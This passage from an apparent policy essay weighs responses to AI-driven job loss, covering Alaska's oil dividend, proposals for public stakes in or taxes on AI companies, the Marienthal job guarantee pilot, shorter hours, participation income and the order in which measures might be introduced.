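A country could instead build up a fund in advance. The Fulcrum, a news site about American democracy, puts Norway's fund at $2.1 trillion, roughly four times the country's GDP. But Norway has oil and only 5.6 million people, and it has been paying into the fund since 1996. An American fund worth three times GDP would need about $90 trillion. The world's sovereign wealth funds, which governments own, together hold a little over $10 trillion.

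### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from the Alaska Permanent Fund since 1982. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, report that voters created the fund because state legislators had quickly spent a windfall of nearly $900 million from oil in the 1970s. The fund invests part of the state's oil royalties for future residents and keeps politicians from spending them.

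Each year the state takes about 10% of the fund's average return over the past five years and divides it equally among eligible applicants. Averaging keeps the payment fairly steady. If the fund earned $5 billion in each of four years and nothing in the fifth, the payment would fall by a fifth instead of disappearing. Applicants must have lived in Alaska for at least a year. Children qualify, as do refugees and permanent residents who aren't citizens. People who spent the previous year in prison for a felony do not.

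Alaska's annual dividend was $331 per person in 1984 and reached $2,072 in 2015. That is too little to live on, so Alaska does not show what people would do if work were optional. Unlike temporary cash trials, though, it shows how permanent payments to a whole state affect jobs.

Jones and Marinescu estimated what Alaska would have been like without the dividend by weighting other states so that their average resembled Alaska before 1982. They found no effect on the share of Alaskans with jobs, but the share working part time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. Full-time workers may have cut their hours, but some of the part-timers may have been people who would otherwise have had no job.

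Jones and Marinescu's preferred explanation is that Alaskans spent the dividend locally, which created work. They calculated from studies of lottery winners that the dividend alone should have lowered employment by 1.7 percentage points. The extra spending should have raised it by about 1.0. Employment held up better in businesses that serve local customers than in industries that sell outside the state, as this explanation predicts. But the payment may be too small for anyone to quit over, and extra spending would create few jobs in an economy where machines did most of the work.

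The dividend gives Alaskans some standing because they receive it as residents, not because they are poor. In a 2017 survey, 40% said it had made quite a bit or a great deal of difference to their lives. But Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for it in 2016, and the next year Alaska's supreme court ruled that the legislature has to approve the payment annually, like other spending.

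One reason the state could do this is that Alaskans do not own the fund. The Intercept (2018) describes a proposal by Matt Bruenig, who runs the left-wing think tank People's Policy Project, to give every citizen one share in a national fund, with some influence over the companies it invested in. Citizens could not sell their shares, so they could not lose them by selling when short of money, but they could not cash out either. Bruenig admits that the shares are partly meant to make the idea easier to explain. A legislature could still change the rules, but it might hesitate if 260 million adults could look up what they own.

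### Taxing AI companies or owning part of them

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, calls for better data on how AI affects jobs and for measures to slow job losses. These include wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker has to take a lower-paid job, and a tax break for employers who keep their staff. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, Amodei expects a large part of the workforce to need long-term income support. He suggests that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains could fund a basic income.

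In January he had warned billionaires that if they did not back a good tax, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob" (Fortune, 2026). Fortune also reported that most companies that only build AI models were losing money, and a tax on profits collects nothing from them. A capital gains tax has a similar gap, because American owners pay it only when they sell and never pay it on shares they keep until death.

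Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, prefers giving people ownership. In May he said he no longer thinks fixed cash payments alone are enough, according to *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026). OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which the company calls "intentionally early and exploratory", includes a Public Wealth Fund. The fund would invest in AI companies and in other firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens.

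The paper leaves open where the fund would get its first assets. In *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, Gardels recalls Altman's earlier idea of taxing large companies 2.5% of their market value each year, paid in shares. If companies issued new shares to pay the tax and the fund never sold any, the fund would own about 22% of the companies after ten years and half after 28. Unlike Amodei's taxes, this one would collect from companies without profits and from owners who never sell their shares.

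The amounts under discussion in Washington are far smaller. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cites a July Financial Times report that Altman wanted each leading AI company to give the government 5% of its shares. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own 50%. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) report in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting* that Altman asked to meet Sanders in June and told him that he could not support that figure. President Trump has also expressed interest in a public stake, but Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found that no legal mechanism for one existed.

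If OpenAI is worth $850 billion, a 5% stake is worth $42.5 billion. A fund with that stake that paid out 4% a year would give each American adult about $6 a year. A 50% stake would give each of them about $64. Stakes in every AI company would add more, but at today's values the payments would still be far too small to live on.

A public stake in AI companies is better understood as insurance. If AI companies never replace many workers, their shares will not be worth much more than now, but people will still have wages. If AI companies come to earn a large part of the country's income, the shares will be worth a great deal just when people need them. This is also the best reply to Futurism's objection that OpenAI's plan would tie the public's wellbeing to the booms and busts of the technology industry. The reply fails if AI takes many jobs but competition keeps AI companies' profits low. The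 gains would then go to the firms that use AI, so a fund would need shares in those firms too.

Public ownership also gives a government a reason to go easy on the companies it regulates. Abdullahi (2026) raises this conflict in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. If a safety rule cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the government would lose about $4 billion on a 5% stake and $42 billion on a 50% stake. Sanders argues that owning half of the shares would let the public make decisions, so it could choose safety over profit. Whether the public would make those decisions depends on who votes the shares. The fund would add to the state's power if the president's appointees vote them, but would spread that power more widely if citizens do, as under Bruenig's plan.

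Critics also doubt the companies' motives. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. A government that owned part of them might be reluctant to let them fail. Neither the tax nor the fund would help the call center worker in Manila, since both would pay only Americans.

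### Would the money only raise prices?

If a government printed money to pay for an income floor and the economy produced no more than before, prices would rise. Suppose people spend $100 a year on 100 loaves of bread. If the government prints another $20 and hands it out, people spend $120 on the same 100 loaves, and a loaf costs $1.20. If the government instead taxes $20 from some people and gives it to others, total spending stays at $100 and a loaf still costs $1. Musk argues that machines will bake another 20 loaves, which would also keep the price at $1.

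Payments that replace lost wages are less likely to cause inflation than payments on top of wages. If machines take over the work of ten people in a hundred, output stays the same, but the ten no longer have wages to spend, and the machines' owners may save much of what they gain. A shortage of customers may then be a bigger danger than inflation. *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026) summarizes an Al Jazeera report in which the futurist Martin Ford makes this point.

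Inflation is still a serious objection to an income floor in two cases. Where housing is scarce, landlords can raise rents, so new homes need to be built as well. Payments may also begin before the economy grows. Anthropic (2026), in a policy framework published with Amodei's essay, warns that the United States could enter a period of mass job loss with large deficits and recent inflation. In that case, it suggests measures that need no new spending, such as changing regulations or moving money within existing budgets.

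### A job for anyone who wants one

An income floor doesn't give people anything in particular to do, and their social standing while they receive it depends on how their neighbors regard them. A job guarantee, a public commitment to offer paid work to anyone who wants it, aims to provide both activity and standing. Austria tested one from October 2020 to March 2024 in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal, where Marie Jahoda had studied mass unemployment 90 years earlier.

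Everyone in Marienthal who had been out of work for at least nine months could join the program described in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025). Participants first had about eight weeks of training and counseling. The employment service then offered them either a subsidized job with an ordinary employer or a place in a new social enterprise. People in the enterprise restored furniture, looked after public gardens, helped elderly residents and built a bike trail, and some of them came up with the projects themselves. Those who could work only part time got part-time jobs. The pay was the legal minimum for the occupation, around €1,500 a month.

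Nobody had to accept a job, and people who refused kept their unemployment benefits. Everyone who got an offer after the training took it. Of 112 eligible people, 80 found work, 45 in the social enterprise, 22 with a subsidized employer and 13 in unsubsidized jobs.

Kasy and Lehner, who helped design the pilot, sorted the first 62 participants into pairs of similar people. One person in each pair, chosen at random, started four months before the other. In February 2021, when only the early group had jobs, its members had much more income and security than the later group. They also reported more structure in their days, more social contact, a stronger sense of shared purpose and more recognition from others. The two groups hardly differed in physical health or in attitudes to risk and trust. Nobody had expected those to change in a few months, so this suggests that participants were not simply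 giving researchers positive answers.

The gains largely persisted a year later, when Kasy and Lehner compared participants with long-term unemployed people in similar towns. People still waiting to start had already felt somewhat better than the unemployed people in those towns. Knowing that a job was coming seems to have helped, though most of the benefit came once they started work.

The pilot gave people both a job and a higher income, and no group received the money alone, so the results can't show how much of the improvement came from the work. The Bangladesh experiment is better evidence on that point. The pilot's first survey also took place during the pandemic, when a reason to leave the house may have been unusually valuable.

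#### Cost and make-work

The pilot had a budget of €7.4 million, or about €66,000 for each eligible person over three and a half years. The state would have spent much of that on benefits anyway. The employment service's spending rose by 28% for a time, and participants' incomes rose by the same amount. Its net costs fell after 18 months, as more people moved into ordinary jobs. The eligible people spent 555 more days in work over the whole period than they otherwise would have.

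Critics of job guarantees also worry that public jobs push out private ones. If each guaranteed job in Gramatneusiedl had destroyed an ordinary one, short-term unemployment there would have risen from about 3% to 4.5%. Kasy and Lehner compared the town with a weighted average of similar towns and found no such rise. Long-term unemployment almost disappeared. Earlier studies mostly found that public employment schemes did little to get people into ordinary jobs afterward, but this pilot aimed mainly to improve people's lives.

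The objection about make-work is harder to answer in an automated economy. A machine may soon restore a chair better than a person can, and the person will know it. The refugees in Bangladesh valued their task because an aid organization wanted the results, so inventing tasks that nobody wants would probably fail. The Austrian enterprise had customers, but it had to find tasks for only 45 people, about 1% of a workforce of 4,000, and it had social workers and instructors to help. If 40% had needed jobs, it would have had to find tasks for about 1,600 people. Work that people value because a person does it, such as keeping an elderly neighbor company, is more likely to last than carpentry.

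From 1933 to 1942 the Civilian Conservation Corps employed close to three million young American men, who lived in camps, planted trees and built parks. Chan and colleagues cite research by Anna Aizer and others that found participants lived about a year longer, grew taller and earned 4.6% more over their lives. The program did not raise their wages or chances of employment in the short run, so an early evaluation would have missed these benefits. A randomized trial of Job Corps, a later program for young people, found similar results.

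Not all of these gains came from work. The camps also provided regular meals and medical care, which probably explain the extra height. Part of the evidence compares men who stayed longer with men who left sooner, and the men who stayed may have been healthier to begin with. The corps was also unfair, since it did not admit women and kept Black and white recruits in separate camps.

A guaranteed job does not provide a secure income either. The Austrian pilot's job offer lasted three years at most, and Gulf citizens found that even well-paid state jobs depend on the state's revenue. In slides on the pilot, Kasy and Lehner (2023) describe job guarantees and basic incomes as outside options, which improve the bargaining position of the worst off. A guaranteed job lets people leave a bad employer, but they need an income floor to do without an employer altogether.

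### Sharing work and rewarding contribution

A society could share out existing jobs instead of creating new ones. OpenAI suggests encouraging employers and unions to try a 32-hour week at full pay while keeping output constant, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says AI could mean a 4-day week*. People who took part in trials of this kind have generally liked them. But if a firm produces as much in 32 hours as it did in 40, its workers gain a free day and it has no reason to hire anyone else. To share work with the unemployed, hours must fall faster than productivity rises. If output per hour stayed the same, a firm that moved 100 people from 40 hours to 32 would need 25 more people to maintain its output.

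Shorter working hours let as many people as possible keep the routine, company and status of a job, and they suit a period when machines do half the work. They don't make incomes more secure, because everyone still depends on a wage, and they stop helping once there is too little work to share.

In *The Case for a Participation Income* (1996), the British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a compromise between an income floor and a work requirement. Everyone who contributes to society would be paid, whether or not they have a job. Employment, studying, looking for work, caring for a child or a frail relative, and regular volunteering would all count. People too ill or disabled to contribute would also qualify. In *Inequality* (2015), he suggested requiring about 35 hours of activity a week.

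Paying people on condition that they contribute to society almost completely answers the reciprocity objection, that people should not receive an income without giving something in return. A mother who cares for her disabled child would receive the payment because of that care, and her neighbors would have little reason to look down on her. Someone who paints harbors might have to teach children to draw for part of the week to qualify. Atkinson thought that voters would support such a payment more readily than an unconditional one.

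But somebody has to check what people do. If 200 million people claimed the payment and each claim took an official one hour a year, the government would need almost 120,000 full-time officials. An hour is too short to establish whether someone spends 35 hours a week looking after his father. In *The Public Administration Case against Participation Income* (2007), Jurgen De Wispelaere and Lindsay Stirton argue that officials would have to choose between intrusive checks and rules so loose that they meant little. Machines could check claims cheaply, but only by monitoring how everyone spends the day. Whoever ran the system could also stop a person's income, so people would have less power to say no than under an unconditional income floor.

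A bonus avoids part of this problem. Everyone would get the floor, and people who took on a recognized role would get more. If an official withdrew the bonus, the person would still have enough to live on. Anthropic proposes a similar arrangement for a period of high unemployment, with higher benefits for displaced workers who take up roles in areas such as child and elder care, teaching, public safety or restoring ecosystems.

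Many such roles could be small, since a job of eight hours a week gives unemployed people much of the mental health benefit of a full-time one. Five people could share one full-time post at a day center, although a person with dementia might prefer to see the same worker each time. OpenAI also wants governments to seek representative public input on decisions that advanced AI makes about people's lives, according to Research Live's *OpenAI encourages employers to convert AI efficiency gains into employee benefits*. Serving on a panel that gives this input would be useful partly because a person does it, so machines could not take over the role without defeating its purpose.

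### Learning to use free time

Amodei thinks that finding purpose matters more in the end than income, but that it is "not something policy can directly address". Governments cannot decide what a person's life is for, but they can make worthwhile activities easier to find and learn, as they already do with libraries, sports grounds and music lessons.

Free access to places such as libraries would not be enough, since the people of Marienthal borrowed fewer books even when the library was free. Aristotle and Russell both thought that people need an education to use leisure well, but many schools now justify what they teach mainly by the jobs it leads to. If few jobs remained, schools could no longer tell bored students that chemistry would help them get a job. They would have to give more time to activities people can keep doing throughout their lives, such as playing an instrument, growing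 food, arguing well or running a club.

One existing model for adults is Denmark's folk high schools, state-subsidized boarding schools where people study subjects such as music, politics or crafts for a few months, without exams or grades. The first opened in 1844. Students choose to go, and many are young people between school and university, so their satisfaction would be weak evidence of how a bored 50-year-old who had lost his job would fare.

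Education of this kind would help most by spreading the choice more fairly. A child whose parents sail and play the piano will probably find ways to fill a free life. Without public teaching, other children would have the same free time but fewer ideas about how to use it. Education would raise people's standing only slowly, as more of them came to admire things other than careers.

### What to do first

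No single institution meets all four requirements, so a society would have to combine several.

| | Income that is hard to withdraw | Worthwhile activity | Standing without an ordinary job | Fair spread of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income floor from taxes | Only while voters support it | No | Better if everyone gets it | Good within one country |
| Citizens' shares in a fund | Better, though values can fall | No | Good, as owners | Good within one country |
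| Job guarantee | No | Good while people want the results | Good | Good for those able to work |
| Shared shorter hours | No | Good | None | Only for people with employers |
| Participation income | No, officials can stop it | Partly | Good | Good for those whose activity counts |
| Education for free time | No | Good | Slow to develop | Good |

Machines will not replace everyone at once, so the order of measures matters. Anthropic ties its measures to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, it would set up investment accounts for every American, pay for wage insurance and retraining, and give tax credits to firms that move staff into new roles. At about 10%, it would extend unemployment insurance automatically and support regulation to slow job losses. The rules would have to apply to all firms, because one that slowed down alone would lose business to the others. If unemployment passed its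 historical peak, benefits would move toward a common minimum. Anthropic considers basic income, public funds and new taxes as options for this stage but does not yet recommend any of them.

Some of the early measures would do harm if they lasted too long. Wage insurance and tax credits for keeping staff help people through a temporary shock, but they also tie income more closely to having a job. Anthropic therefore expects some of them to be phased out if most people can no longer find work.

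Savings have to start early because they grow slowly. An account that began with $10,000 and grew by 5% a year would hold about $26,500 after 20 years, enough to pay out roughly $1,060 a year at 4%. Paying out $15,000 a year at that rate would take $375,000. If people could spend their individual accounts on retraining, the accounts would also run down just when jobs disappeared. A common fund that buys shares every year is likely to do better.

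Relying on the unemployment rate as a signal is risky. Suppose ten people in a labor force of 100 are looking for work, so the rate is 10%. If five of them give up looking, they leave the labor force and the rate falls to 5 out of 95, or 5.3%, so the crisis could appear to be over although nobody had found a job. Anthropic recommends also watching wages, labor's share of income and the size of the labor force. Setting the thresholds for extra unemployment benefits in advance still has a clear advantage, because Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions in the middle of a recession.

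Unemployment insurance and wage insurance also miss the people hit hardest by the early losses. Both depend on a previous wage, which a graduate who has never had a job doesn't have, and most of the white-collar shortfall of 2026 comes from employers not hiring. Anthropic would offer monthly payments to new entrants who can't find work, but only once unemployment reached about 10% and after a period of documented search. It would be fairer to start those payments now, along with a small job guarantee for young people, since the Civilian Conservation Corps did lasting good for men who were mostly in their late teens and early twenties.

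While most adults still have jobs, the norm to work will probably stay strong, and people who live on a payment will feel it. Guaranteed jobs and shorter hours therefore deserve more of the money at this stage. As vacancies disappear, requiring people to look for work makes less sense, and a government could raise the income floor and drop the conditions for receiving it. If it ended job programs before the floor was high enough, people would lose their wages and have too little to live on. Without a higher floor, though, it would have to keep creating jobs for people who would rather do something else, such as paint.

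Poor countries may have to take these steps with far less money. Only 52% of the world's population has any social protection, according to the International Labour Organization figures that Anthropic cites. Countries would first need a reliable way to identify and pay everyone else.
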